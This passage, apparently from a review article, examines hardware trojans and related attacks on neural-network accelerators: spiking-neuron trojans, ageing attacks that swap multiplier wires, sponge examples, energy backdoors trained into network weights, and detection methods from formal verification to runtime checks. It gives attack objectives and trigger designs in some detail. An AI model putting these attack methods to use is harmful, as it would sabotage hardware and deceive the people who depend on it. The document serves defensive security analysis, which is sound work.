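Targeting the most damaging neuron outside the output layer reduced each network's accuracy to roughly the level of random guessing. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 8.9% for handwritten digits, from 86.4% to 9.1% for gestures and from 76.6% to 5.2% for spoken digits. Raptis and colleagues avoided the output layer because it has so few neurons that a defender could inspect them all.

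The trigger is a short pattern of pulses from the infected neuron. For the gesture network, the team chose a ten-step pattern that never appeared in the dataset's 1,341 recordings. It then took about two minutes to compute an input that would make the neuron produce this pattern. The input lasts 15 milliseconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for a normal recording. It looks nothing like a gesture, so the attacker must either feed data to the device directly or flash a very unusual pattern at its sensor.

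The trojan also worked on an FPGA, in an accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the network classified every card as hearts. The trojan increased the number of lookup tables by 0.14%, from 44,704 to 44,766.

This attack could also count as an attack on integrity, since the chip still gives answers. Raptis and colleagues call it denial of service because a memory element keeps the neuron firing for all later inputs, which makes the accelerator useless. The paper treats this condition as permanent, but turning the power off should clear the memory element, and the attacker would then have to show the trigger again.

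The paper doesn't provide evidence that this trojan drains the battery. It gives the accelerator's power as 3.516 watts without the trojan and 3.517 watts with it, but both figures apply before activation. At that rate, the dormant trojan would shorten the life of a 10 watt-hour battery by three seconds out of almost three hours. Spiking hardware uses much of its energy when neurons fire, so the extra pulses after activation should use some energy, but they can also silence other neurons. In the card test, one output neuron fired far more often than before and another far less. Total energy use could rise only slightly, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

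### Wearing out the multipliers

Attacks that make a chip age faster are a closer parallel to a trojan with no immediate effect. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes one such attack on neural accelerators. A foundry or a supplier of third-party IP swaps some of the wires inside the multipliers, without adding any circuits or a trigger. The chip works correctly until it has aged enough to make mistakes.

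The attack relies on an effect called negative bias temperature instability. It affects PMOS transistors, one of the two types in ordinary logic circuits. A PMOS transistor conducts when its input is 0, and while it does, electric charge slowly becomes trapped in its insulating layer. The trapped charge raises the voltage the transistor needs in order to switch, so it becomes slower. If a transistor's input is 0 for a share $s$ of the time, its total stress after a time $T$ is

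$$s \times T$$

Over four years of continuous use, a transistor is under stress for about 17,500 hours if $s = 0.5$ and about 31,500 hours if $s = 0.9$.

A multiplier consists largely of small adders that each add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, but each input wire leads to different transistors. Suppose an adder receives 1, 1 and 0. If someone swaps the last two wires, it receives 1, 0 and 1 and still produces the same result. But a transistor on the second wire now has a 0 at its input instead of a 1, which puts it under stress.

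An attacker can use this freedom to concentrate the stress on transistors in the multiplier's slowest path, the longest chain of adders that a signal passes through. This path limits the multiplier's speed. Heidary and Joardar work through the path one adder at a time, trying all six possible orders of the wires, simulating the ageing and keeping the most damaging order.

They tested two standard types of multiplier. An array multiplier adds its partial results row by row, while a Wallace tree adds many of them in parallel to save time. For 8-bit versions, the attack caused the following additional delay after four years, compared with normal ageing:

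| Share of adders rewired on the slowest path | Array multiplier | Wallace tree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 19% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% | 48% |

Manufacturers expect chips to slow down, so they leave some spare time in each clock cycle. The results stay correct as long as the extra delay fits into this margin. Once the delay exceeds it, the chip stores the results of some multiplications before they are complete, as it does when a trojan disturbs the clock. The networks in the simulations therefore began to lose accuracy only after the margin had run out.

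Rewiring only the slowest path of an 8-bit array multiplier caused errors for 3% of all possible input pairs after four years. Rewiring every adder raised this to 16%, because many more pairs then depended on a slow path. Heidary and Joardar also simulated two earlier ageing trojans for comparison, which caused errors for 7% and 2% of pairs.

Even a few wrong multiplication results can reduce a neural network's accuracy. After four years with every adder rewired, Darknet, an image network, had lost 55 percentage points of accuracy. BERT, a language model, had lost about 15 points when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. BERT may be less robust than this comparison suggests, because random guessing is right half the time on a task with two answers.

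These results come from simulations of circuits in a 22-nanometre process, and nobody has shown the effect on a manufactured accelerator. They also depend on the safety margin, which Heidary and Joardar set to cover exactly the worst natural ageing expected over four years. A more cautious manufacturer would set a larger margin, which would delay the errors or prevent them during the product's lifetime. A chip that spends most of its life switched off would also age more slowly.

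The results may also depend on the number format. The experiments disturbed only the digits of floating-point numbers and left the sign and exponent intact, which limits the size of each error. With 8-bit integers, a late signal in one of the highest bits of a product could do more damage, but the experiments didn't cover this case.

This counts as a hardware trojan because it is a deliberate and hidden change to the design, even though it consists only of swapped wires. The attacker gives up control over when it acts and what it does, so it is unsuitable for an attack on a particular day, but it could ruin a manufacturer's reputation or force customers to replace their chips early. Heidary and Joardar mention an earlier attack on a chip's internal network that was designed to delay the failure until the warranty has expired.

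### Why energy use depends on the input

Attackers can also waste an accelerator's energy without tampering with the chip, because some accelerators use more energy for some inputs than for others. The main reason is zero skipping, in which the accelerator skips multiplications by the zeros that ReLU produces. If half of a neuron's 1,200 inputs are zero, the accelerator performs only 600 multiplications for that neuron. If an attacker's input makes only a fifth of them zero, it performs 960, or 60% more.

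The whole accelerator's energy use rises by less than 60%, because zero skipping doesn't remove all the other work, such as moving weights. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with an energy ratio, which is the estimated energy on an ASIC that exploits zeros divided by the energy on the same ASIC without that ability. A ratio of 100% means that the zeros saved no energy.

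The ratio also limits how much extra energy an attack can use. For ResNet-18, the ratio averaged 86.6% on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, so even an input that produced no zeros could increase the energy by at most about 15% (1/0.866 ≈ 1.15). For MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, the limit is 23% on the same photographs.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input that an attacker computes to make a network use as much energy as possible. On an accelerator with zero skipping, that means keeping the number of zeros low. In the notation of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the attacker looks for the input

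$$x_{\text{sponge}} = \arg\max_x \sum_l \lVert a^{(l)}(x) \rVert_0$$

where $a^{(l)}(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts how many of them are not zero. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase this count. The attack as they describe it requires knowledge of the network's weights.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Sponge Examples* (2020) and reported energy increases of 10 to 200 times on vision and language models. They ran their inputs on ordinary processors, graphics chips and a simulated ASIC. Increases of that size require inputs that make the system do more work overall, since zero skipping can't account for them if its ceiling is 15% or 23%. For example, a language model that writes text repeats its calculation for each piece of a word it adds, so an input that leads to a very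 long answer can use many times more energy than one that needs a short answer.

The figures for image networks are far less dramatic. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compared several attacks with the same energy estimate:

| Network and photographs | Normal photographs | Sponge examples | Plain-colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.8% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
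| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.2% |

The sponge examples in the table come from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful images. They raised the average ratio by at most 1.5 percentage points and slightly lowered it for MobileNet-V2. A second method did worse on average in all four tests.

Muller and colleagues, who found that flat surfaces leave the fewest zeros, later proposed the images of almost uniform colour. These images take much less time to produce than sponge examples and did better in three of the four tests. They are also easy to recognise, because a camera rarely captures a blank scene. A filter could reject them before they reached the network, although a covered lens would have much the same effect as an attack.

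### An energy backdoor in the weights

Attackers who control a network's training can make it waste energy on ordinary inputs. For some training samples, Cinà and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the network for producing fewer zeros. The network then uses more energy on all inputs while keeping its accuracy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues build on this work, and Wang and colleagues later carried out the attack on real mobile devices. Because the extra consumption never stops, an owner could notice it by comparing the network with a clean one.

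The energy backdoor limits the waste to images that carry a mark. The mark is a faint ramp of brightness across the picture. Unlike a model backdoor, the attack should leave the network's answers correct. In simplified notation, the training maximises

$$E_{\text{marked}} - \lambda_1\left(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{marked}}\right) - \lambda_2 E_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $E$ is the estimated energy for marked or clean images, $L$ measures how wrong the answers are, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the other goals. The attacker rewards high energy use on marked images and penalises it on clean ones.

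Counting zeros directly doesn't work well in training, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives no hint which way to adjust a weight. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation for each activation $a$:

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.0001, an activation of 0 counts as 0 and one of 0.1 already counts as 0.99, so training can gradually push activations away from zero.

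Training has two phases. In the first, the network learns to tell marked images from clean ones by putting the marked ones in an extra class. In the second, the attacker removes that class and trains the network to label marked images correctly, while keeping the energy terms. Fewer than 5% of the training images carry the mark.

| Network and photographs | Energy ratio, clean network | Backdoored network, clean images | Backdoored network, marked images | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, marked images |
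|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.8% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 72.9% | 66.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.7% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 72.7% | 60.7% |

The mark raises the energy ratio by only about one percentage point. Compared with a clean network, marked images use between 0.8% and 3.1% more energy. If the accelerator used all the power in the 200-hour example and every image carried the mark, the battery would still last 194 hours. For ResNet-18, plain-colour images wasted more energy on average than the backdoor.

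The backdoor is also not always well hidden. On Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet-V2's accuracy fell by 12 points on marked images, and ResNet-18's fell by almost five points even on clean ones. An owner would be more likely to notice these errors than the change in battery life. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that the networks were too small to learn all the competing goals at once. They show that training can link energy use to a hidden mark, but they calculated the energy figures from the activations instead of measuring them on a chip.

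None of these attacks alters the hardware, so replacing the malicious weights or blocking the unusual inputs stops them. A trojan that turned off zero skipping would be harder to remove and could waste more energy. It would raise the energy ratio to 100% for every image, increasing energy use by 15% to 24% for the networks in the table, without changing any answer. If the accelerator accounted for half of the 50 milliwatts in the battery example, the battery would last between 179 and 186 hours instead of 200. In accelerators where zero skipping also saves time, the trojan would slow the network, so a simple speed test might reveal it.

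## How such trojans can be detected, and what each method misses

A speed test might expose a trojan that turns off zero skipping, but other payloads need other tests. A trojan that leaks data usually leaves every answer correct, so checking the answers won't reveal it. That check does catch a trojan that causes wrong answers, but only if the tester happens to trigger it. A trojan that drains the battery must draw extra current while it acts, which a tester can measure.

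Whether a method can find a trojan also depends on when the trojan was added. Engineers who check a design before manufacture can't find a circuit that the foundry adds later. Engineers who compare the finished chip with its design files can find that circuit, but not one that a supplier had already hidden in the files.

| Method | What the tester needs | Works best against | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
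| Functional testing | Correct answers for comparison | Frequent errors | Rare triggers, leaks, drains |
| Formal verification | Source code and a list of rules | Leaks and errors | Whatever the rules leave out, changes by the foundry |
| Machine-learning scan | Source code and labelled examples | Circuits that resemble known trojans | Unfamiliar trojans, changes by the foundry |
| Power comparison | A clean chip or a good model of one | Drains, large circuits | Small or dormant circuits |
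| Imaging | A trusted layout and a laboratory | Added or rerouted circuits | Trojans already in the layout |
| Checks during use | Extra circuits or a trusted checker | Errors as they occur | Leaks, in most cases |

According to Lee and colleagues, the main limitation of current defences is that many work only against a particular type of trigger or payload. The defender doesn't know in advance which type the attacker chose.

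### Functional testing

Functional testing is inexpensive, and a confirmed wrong output is strong evidence that something is wrong with the chip. But a trojan that stays dormant under standard test inputs usually goes undetected, as *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging Dual Domain Features* points out.

In the 2012 CSAW Embedded Systems Challenge, students were given 32 FPGA configuration files and asked which ones contained trojans. Patterson, Mills and colleagues describe their team's approach in *A Multi-Faceted Approach to FPGA-Based Trojan Circuit Detection*. Of the 32 files, 24 held versions of a simple circuit with an 8-bit input and no memory, so the team could try all 256 inputs on each. Two files gave 80 wrong outputs, and two others gave exactly one. Testing only 100 random inputs would have missed that single wrong output 61% of the time.

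The other eight files held a circuit with 147 one-bit memory elements. It can be in $2^{147}$ states, far too many to test, so the team fed it random data. Two files failed immediately, a third failed after 3.5 hours and a fourth after eight hours. The team judged the remaining four clean after four hours without an error, which is weak evidence because another file had taken eight hours to fail. The two late failures are also doubtful, because the connection between the test boards was noisy and a single garbled bit would have looked like a trojan. The paper doesn't give the contest's correct answers, so the team's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

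A neural accelerator is hard to test for trojans because it has too many possible inputs to try them all. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take $256^{784}$ different forms, and a sequential trigger may activate only after several particular images in a row.

Testers can still make an attacker's job harder by controlling what the attacker knows. The trojans of Odetola's group react to values around the three-standard-deviation limit, which the attacker estimates from the customer's validation images. Lee and colleagues describe a defence in which the customer supplies validation images with a different distribution from the real data. The attacker then sets the limit in the wrong place, so the trojan may never activate in use, or may activate often enough for a tester to notice. The defence requires few extra resources, but an attacker who can guess what the accelerator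 is for may find suitable images elsewhere.

Longer tests on the finished board also help detect trojans triggered by simple counters. *FINN-Tro*, whose trojans passed every check in the design flow, calls for stronger checks at the design stage.

### Formal verification of the design

Simulation tries only some of the inputs to a design, but formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them, so an engineer doesn't have to guess the trojan's trigger. The engineer writes a rule that the design must obey, and a program called a model checker either proves that the design always obeys it or produces a counterexample.

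Chen and colleagues tried this on their hardware network for handwritten digits. They built five versions with different payloads. Four feed wrong pixels or weights to the convolution module, and the fifth leaks the weights. With the triggers deliberately activated, the network's accuracy was as follows:

| Payload | Accuracy on 5,000 images |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replaces one of nine pixel inputs | 96.96% |
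| Replaces five of nine pixel inputs | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel inputs | 11.40% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

An accuracy test would therefore miss the leak even while it was happening, and might miss the replacement of a single pixel input.

The team then wrote rules about where data may travel. One requires all numbers used in a calculation to come from the chip's memory. To test it, the model checker looks for a path from the data request to the convolution module that bypasses the memory. Another rule allows weights and offsets to reach the output only through the convolution module. JasperGold, a commercial verification program, found a forbidden path in all five infected designs. On average this took 0.3 seconds and 300 kilobytes of memory, whereas a week of random simulation had found nothing. The program also displayed the path, so an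 engineer could see where the trojan had diverted the data.

Detecting all five trojans is a good result, but the same people designed the trojans and wrote the rules, so they knew where to look. They also don't report a false-alarm rate. However, the rules describe how data should move through any accelerator of this type and are not tailored to the five trojans, so an engineer could write them without suspecting a particular attack.

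Rules about paths can miss a trojan that hides the weights within the normal results, because it might send them through the convolution module and so break neither rule. To catch it, the engineer would need a further rule that the module's output always equals the specified sum. Chen and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for each module's calculations. Such a rule should also expose a constant added to an output score, if the engineer applies it to the right circuit.

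Even a complete set of such rules would not detect Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack. Their rewired multiplier still gives the right product for every pair of numbers, so the proof would succeed.

The other difficulty is size. Every additional bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit can be in, so 100 bits allow about $10^{30}$ states. Model checkers avoid going through the states one by one, but a design can still be too large for them. Engineers therefore tend to verify a chip in pieces, which can miss a trojan whose parts lie in different pieces. Accelerators may be easier to verify than other large chips because they consist largely of identical processing elements, and one proof can cover all exact copies.

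Writing the rules takes skilled people a lot of time, and language models might do some of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys such methods, with AI accelerators as its main application. Lee and colleagues also expect language models to help find weaknesses in designs, but note that attackers can use the same models to generate trojans from a design's source code.

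### Machine-learning scans of design code

Engineers can train a classifier on designs with and without trojans instead of writing rules. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph neural network, which takes a web of connected points as input.

Their software first turns the source code into such a web. Each point is a signal, a constant or an operation, and links run from each value to the values it depends on. The network then combines each point's description with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, each description includes information from up to two links away. The network then combines all the descriptions into one verdict on the whole design. For example, a counter that suddenly takes control of an important signal might leave a recognisable pattern.

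The collection contained 51 designs, 40 with trojans and 11 without. Some came from TrustHub, the public collection that Krieg examined, and others from an open-source processor on GitHub. The designs named in the paper are encryption circuits, small processors and a serial interface. None is a neural accelerator. In the results below, the detection rate is the share of infected designs that the scanner flagged, and precision is the share of flagged designs that were infected. The last row shows the scores a scanner would get by flagging every design.

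| Scanner | Detection rate | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 92.3% | 98.7% | 92.4% |
| Three layers | 86.6% | 93.9% | 81.3% |
| Five layers | 70.7% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The two-layer scanner is clearly better than flagging everything, while the five-layer one has a lower overall accuracy. Thorat and colleagues compressed the two-layer scanner's weights to 4 bits to save memory, which lowered its precision to 92.2% and its accuracy to 88.3%.

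The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but its detection rate and precision imply that the two-layer scanner flagged about 5% of clean designs. This estimate is very rough, because a single false alarm among the 11 clean designs would be a rate of 9%.

The precision is also high because almost four out of five designs in the collection are infected. Suppose a company scans 1,000 third-party blocks and only one contains a trojan. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scanner flags about 50 clean blocks and probably the infected one, so only about one flag in 51 is correct. The scan would still be useful, since engineers could examine about 51 blocks closely instead of 1,000. But they would need another method to examine them, and there would be an 8% chance that the scanner had missed the infected block.

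A more basic objection is that a scanner learns to recognise the trojans in its training data, which may be unlike those of a competent attacker. Very few of the TrustHub trojans met all of Krieg's criteria, and a scanner that reliably finds clumsy trojans may do much worse with careful ones. Thorat and colleagues report signs of overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning a general pattern) when they compared their scanner with two earlier ones on small groups of designs.

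*SALTY* (2025) presents a scanner that uses explanation techniques to work out why its classifier makes mistakes, and then removes some of its false detections. The paper compares the scanner with seven other methods on more than 15 TrustHub designs and reports that it found trojans in designs unlike any in its training data. This is encouraging, but those unfamiliar designs also came from TrustHub. A tougher test would be to let an attacker with a copy of the scanner keep altering a trojan until the scanner missed it.

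### Comparing power with a golden chip

An added circuit uses some power even before it is triggered, so a tester can compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a golden chip, one known to be clean.

Patterson and colleagues used this method on the contest files that held the simple circuit. The files came in groups of four, and in four of the groups functional testing had found no errors at all. Measuring the current separated each of these groups into two pairs:

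| Group | Files judged clean | Files judged infected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.62 mA | 35.72 mA | 0.3% |
| 4 | 35.60 mA | 35.69 mA | 0.2% |
| 5 | 35.60 mA | 41.59 mA | 17% |
| 6 | 35.64 mA | 36.93 mA | 3.6% |

The team averaged 500 readings per file. Readings varied by about 0.4 milliamps, so an average of 500 independent ones should vary by only 0.018 milliamps. The smallest difference in the table is more than four times that, so it is unlikely to be noise. But in groups 1 and 2 the current readings were inconclusive, and the team relied on the wrong outputs instead. This supports the view of Lee and colleagues that functional and side-channel testing work best together.

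However, the team loaded all the files onto the same FPGA board, so the silicon was identical each time. A customer who buys ASICs has to compare different chips, and no two use exactly the same power. Small differences in manufacture change the transistors' length and the voltage at which they switch. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* calls these variations the main reason side-channel methods fail to find trojans.

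Suppose the power use of clean chips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. A trojan that adds 0.1% moves a chip by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is lost in the normal variation. A trojan that adds 20% moves it by four. If the tester rejects every chip that uses at least 15% more power than average, or three standard deviations, the results are:

| Power added by the trojan | Shift in standard deviations | Share of chips rejected |
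|---|---|---|
| None (clean chip) | 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.26% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2 | 16% |
| 20% | 4 | 84% |

The 10-milliwatt drain in the earlier battery example raises a 50-milliwatt chip's power by 20%, so a tester would probably catch it while it was active. Before it is triggered, the same trojan might add only 0.1%. *HAMLOCK*'s circuits, which add at most 3.39% by the paper's estimate, would rarely stand out either.

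Averaging repeated measurements of the same chip removes the instrument's noise, but not the permanent differences between chips. Averaging over many chips would work in principle, but the tester would need about 45,000 infected chips and as many golden ones to make an increase of 0.1% stand out by three standard deviations.

Measuring small regions is more promising. If an accelerator has 256 processing elements that account for nearly all its power, a trojan that draws 0.1% of the total adds about 26% to the power of the element containing it. A tester who could measure each element separately might notice the difference. The neighbouring elements sit on the same chip and do the same work, so they can take the place of a golden chip. The comparison would fail if the attacker put the trojan into every element, or into a part that exists only once, such as the memory controller.

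A golden chip can be hard to find, and if the foundry infected every chip it made, none exists. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) argues that the lack of such references makes many existing methods impractical, and proposes electromagnetic measurements that don't need one. Lee and colleagues cite another approach that maps a chip in fine detail and uses a neural network to pick out unusual spots without being shown a clean example.

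*An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (Puspa, Enan and colleagues, 2024) and *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) apply machine learning to the power recordings themselves. A trained network may recognise patterns over time that a simple average hides. But it can only detect a trojan that leaves some mark on the recording, and an attacker can reduce that mark by cutting the power to the payload until the trigger occurs.

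### Imaging the manufactured chip

A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer under a microscope and compare the pictures with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. According to Lee and colleagues, this imaging can reveal the complete layout, and people have used it to recover entire designs. An added circuit has to take up space on the chip, so this method can find it whether it leaks data, causes errors or drains the battery, and however rare its trigger is.

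According to Patterson and colleagues, the procedure destroys the chip, needs specialised and often expensive equipment, and doesn't prove that the other chips in the batch are clean. It also can't detect a trojan in an FPGA's configuration file, because the chip itself is unaltered.

The sampling problem is worse when the attacker infects only some of the chips. The formula for accidental triggers applies here too, with $p$ as the share of infected chips and $N$ as the number of chips examined. Examining one chip is enough if they are all infected, but if one in 100 is infected, the laboratory has to destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of picking an infected one. A foundry normally prints a whole production run from the same set of masks, the stencils that define each layer. A trojan in the masks is therefore in every chip, so a small sample is good evidence of whether the masks were altered.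 It is only weak evidence that nobody swapped a few chips on their way to a particular buyer.

The *HAMLOCK* accelerator for ResNet-18 covers about 2.8 square millimetres, so an image of one layer at 10 nanometres per pixel contains about 28 billion pixels. Software has to search that image for a trojan less than 10 micrometres across. Dirt or damage from removing the layers can look like an alteration and cause false alarms.

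Comparing ordinary pictures of a chip's wiring with its layout files can miss some trojans. Becker changed only the doping of a few transistors, so the wires and transistor outlines would still match the layout. The comparison also cannot reveal a trojan that a dishonest supplier or design tool put into the layout itself, because the pictures and the files would agree.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

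A designer can also try to stop the foundry from adding a circuit. An attacker needs gaps between components and spare capacity for wires, and a typical layout has both. The designer can remove much of this space by packing the components tightly and routing the wires carefully.

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues organised a contest to find out how well this works, and reported it in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025). Four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, defended layouts of five ciphers and a hash function for a 7-nanometre process, and three experts in security and chip design attacked them. In the qualifying round, the organisers scored the layouts on how much usable space and wiring capacity remained. In the final, the attackers inserted trojans using engineering change orders, like the one behind the 65-nanometre prototype described earlier.

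Under the rules, a defended layout had to meet every timing and manufacturing requirement, as a commercial one would. Neither side could use filler or spare cells, which would have made some attacks and defences trivial. Even the most highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

The contest tested prevention, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. It suggests that a dense layout alone won't stop a capable foundry from inserting a trojan, although it may force the attacker to use a smaller one or disturb the original wiring. Knechtel and colleagues published the layouts, trojans and scoring software. None of the six designs was a neural accelerator, which is usually much larger than a single cipher circuit, and its designer would have to avoid leaving a useful gap anywhere on it.

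### Checks while the chip runs

A trojan that stays inactive during testing must activate later to be useful to the attacker, and checks during normal operation can catch it then.

Lee and colleagues describe a method that adds a spare processing element to repeat the work of each regular element in turn. Any difference between the two results indicates a fault or a trojan. If there are 256 regular elements and the spare moves on to the next one after every image, it needs at most 256 images to find an element that keeps giving wrong results. But if the trojan corrupts a single element for a single image, the chance of catching it is only 1 in 256. Sixteen spares would raise the chance to 1 in 16, but would enlarge the array by about 6%.

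A spare element with the same trojan as the others might make the same mistake, and the comparison would then find no difference. The method also doesn't cover later circuits, such as the one where *FINN-Tro* alters the output scores.

A trusted processor can instead check the result mathematically, with far less work than the calculation itself. The following is a simplified version of the idea. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and returns the sums $y = Wx$. Before the accelerator starts, the processor chooses a secret list of random numbers $r$ and calculates $s = r^{\mathsf T}W$. For each image it then tests whether

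$$r \cdot y = s \cdot x$$

If the layer has 1,200 inputs and 1,200 neurons, the accelerator performs 1.44 million multiplications and the checker 2,400. The checker works with remainders after division by a large prime $p$. If any sum is wrong, the test still passes with probability $1/p$, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. The accelerator can't tailor wrong sums to pass the test because it has no access to $r$.

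Lee and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme, called a verifiable ASIC, in which the chip must respond to a series of challenges about its calculations, including the activation functions. An infected chip has a negligible chance of giving a wrong result and still passing every challenge. This is the strongest protection against wrong results, because it works for any trigger and any change to the arithmetic. But it adds overhead to the chip, the checker must be free of trojans, and a trojan that leaks data or wastes power would pass every challenge.

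Sensors can cover some of those other payloads. In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues propose an array of electromagnetic sensors that detects and locates a trojan during operation. If a chip is measured over time, its own earlier behaviour can serve as the reference, so differences between chips no longer matter. A drain that suddenly raised a chip's power from 50 to 60 milliwatts should be easy to notice. The main difficulty is that ordinary work also changes the power use, for instance when an image produces fewer zeros. A trojan active since the first measurement would not cause a sudden change.

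Designers can also try to keep the trigger from working. Lee and colleagues describe schemes that shuffle an image's pixels or replace their values before the accelerator receives them. This makes it difficult for an attacker to use a trigger that needs a pattern in a particular place or order. A trigger that depends only on a certain value can still go off.

Designers can apply masking, which encryption chips already use, against leaks through power use. It should weaken attacks that rely on an ordinary side channel, such as the network that Meyers trained to reveal its answers. However, according to Lee and colleagues, one masked design that split the values in its multiply-and-add circuits into three shares used 37.9 times as much energy as an unprotected accelerator. That design would also fail against a trojan that could tap and combine all three shares.

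### Encrypting memory outside the chip

An accelerator can protect the data it keeps in DRAM by encrypting each block and storing a cryptographic hash with it. The hash is a short code that can be calculated only with a secret key. It also covers a counter, so that nobody can replace a block with an older copy unnoticed. When the accelerator reads the block back, it recalculates the hash and rejects the data if the result doesn't match the stored hash.

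Encrypting and hashing the data in memory stops most tampering outside the chip. Someone who probes the bus or removes the memory sees only encrypted data. If Rowhammer or a trojan in the memory chip flips a bit, the hash no longer matches.

Encrypting the weights and checking their hash don't stop a trojan inside the accelerator, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before its processing elements can use them. A trojan placed after decryption can copy the weights, or replace them once the chip has checked the hash. The weight-swapping trojan of Warnecke and colleagues could work this way if the chip checked the data before the trojan made its substitution.

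Encryption hinders a trojan in the memory controller, like that of Hu and colleagues, only if the data are already encrypted when they reach the controller. The trojan then can't recognise a pattern in an image or insert an adversarial patch. It could still corrupt the data, and the accelerator would then reject them and perhaps stop working. It could also still detect a new image from the ratio of reads to writes. Lee and colleagues point out that encryption leaves the addresses and the type of each request visible, and that an observer can use them to reconstruct a network's structure.

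Encryption can make a leak more practical because all the protection depends on the secret key, which the chip may keep in a special register. An attacker who has the device needs a trojan to leak only this key instead of 19 million bits of weights. At a signal level of 1%, a trojan side channel could leak a 128-bit key in about a tenth of a second, and the attacker could then decrypt the contents of the DRAM.

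The protection also slows the accelerator, because all data must pass through the encryption circuits and the chip must read a whole block to check its hash, even when it needs only part of the block. Matching the blocks to the order in which the accelerator uses its data improved performance by up to 33% in one study that Lee and colleagues cite. The accelerator's fixed schedule also helps, because it makes the counters much easier to manage than in an ordinary processor. Some schemes reduce this overhead by encrypting only the most important weights. This makes a stolen network far less accurate but leaves the user's data unprotected.

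### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption goes further and keeps the data encrypted even while the accelerator computes on it. The chip can add and multiply encrypted numbers, so adding the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted 7. A hospital could encrypt a scan, send it to a cloud service and receive an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital could decrypt.

A trojan in the accelerator could then leak only encrypted data, whichever hidden channel it used. Lee and colleagues stress that this privacy doesn't depend on trusted hardware in the cloud. The hospital's own computer still has to be clean, because it holds the key and the original scan.

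The encryption also disables many triggers, since a trojan can't detect a mark in an image it can't read. But it doesn't guarantee correct answers, because in these schemes anybody can add a known constant to an encrypted number without the key. A trojan triggered by a counter could in principle add a large constant to one encrypted score, much as *FINN-Tro* does with ordinary scores. It could also still waste energy. To get reliable answers, a user would also need a proof of correct computation.

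Computing on encrypted data is slow. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the chip eventually has to remove it in a step called bootstrapping. In early 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that this step took several seconds to several minutes, depending on the settings, and could take up 95% of the time needed to run or train a deep network. An FPGA design called FAB was 9.5 to 456 times as fast as earlier implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips. ASICs are faster still, but they need large on-chip memories and expensive manufacturing processes. A delay of minutes might be acceptable for a hospital scan, but even a few seconds is too long for a car that has to recognise a stop sign.

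## Whether such attacks are a realistic threat

Most of these defences make a chip slower, larger or more expensive to check, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. A trojan in a neural accelerator is a realistic threat only if five things are true of the same attacker:

1. They have access to the chip's design or manufacture.
2. Their change survives testing.
3. They know enough about the network, which the customer may choose later.
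4. They can deliver the trigger or collect the leak.
5. No easier attack would give them the same result.

These five conditions aren't independent. If they were, and each were 50% likely, all five would hold only about 3% of the time. But a government that can influence a foundry probably also has chip designers, agents who can get near a device, and the patience to wait for years. A large state is therefore more likely than a criminal gang to meet all five conditions.

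### Access to the chip

Christof Paar, a hardware security researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, traces most of the academic research to the US Department of Defense's 2005 warning about malicious foundries. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (2022), he also counts the chip's own maker among the possible attackers.

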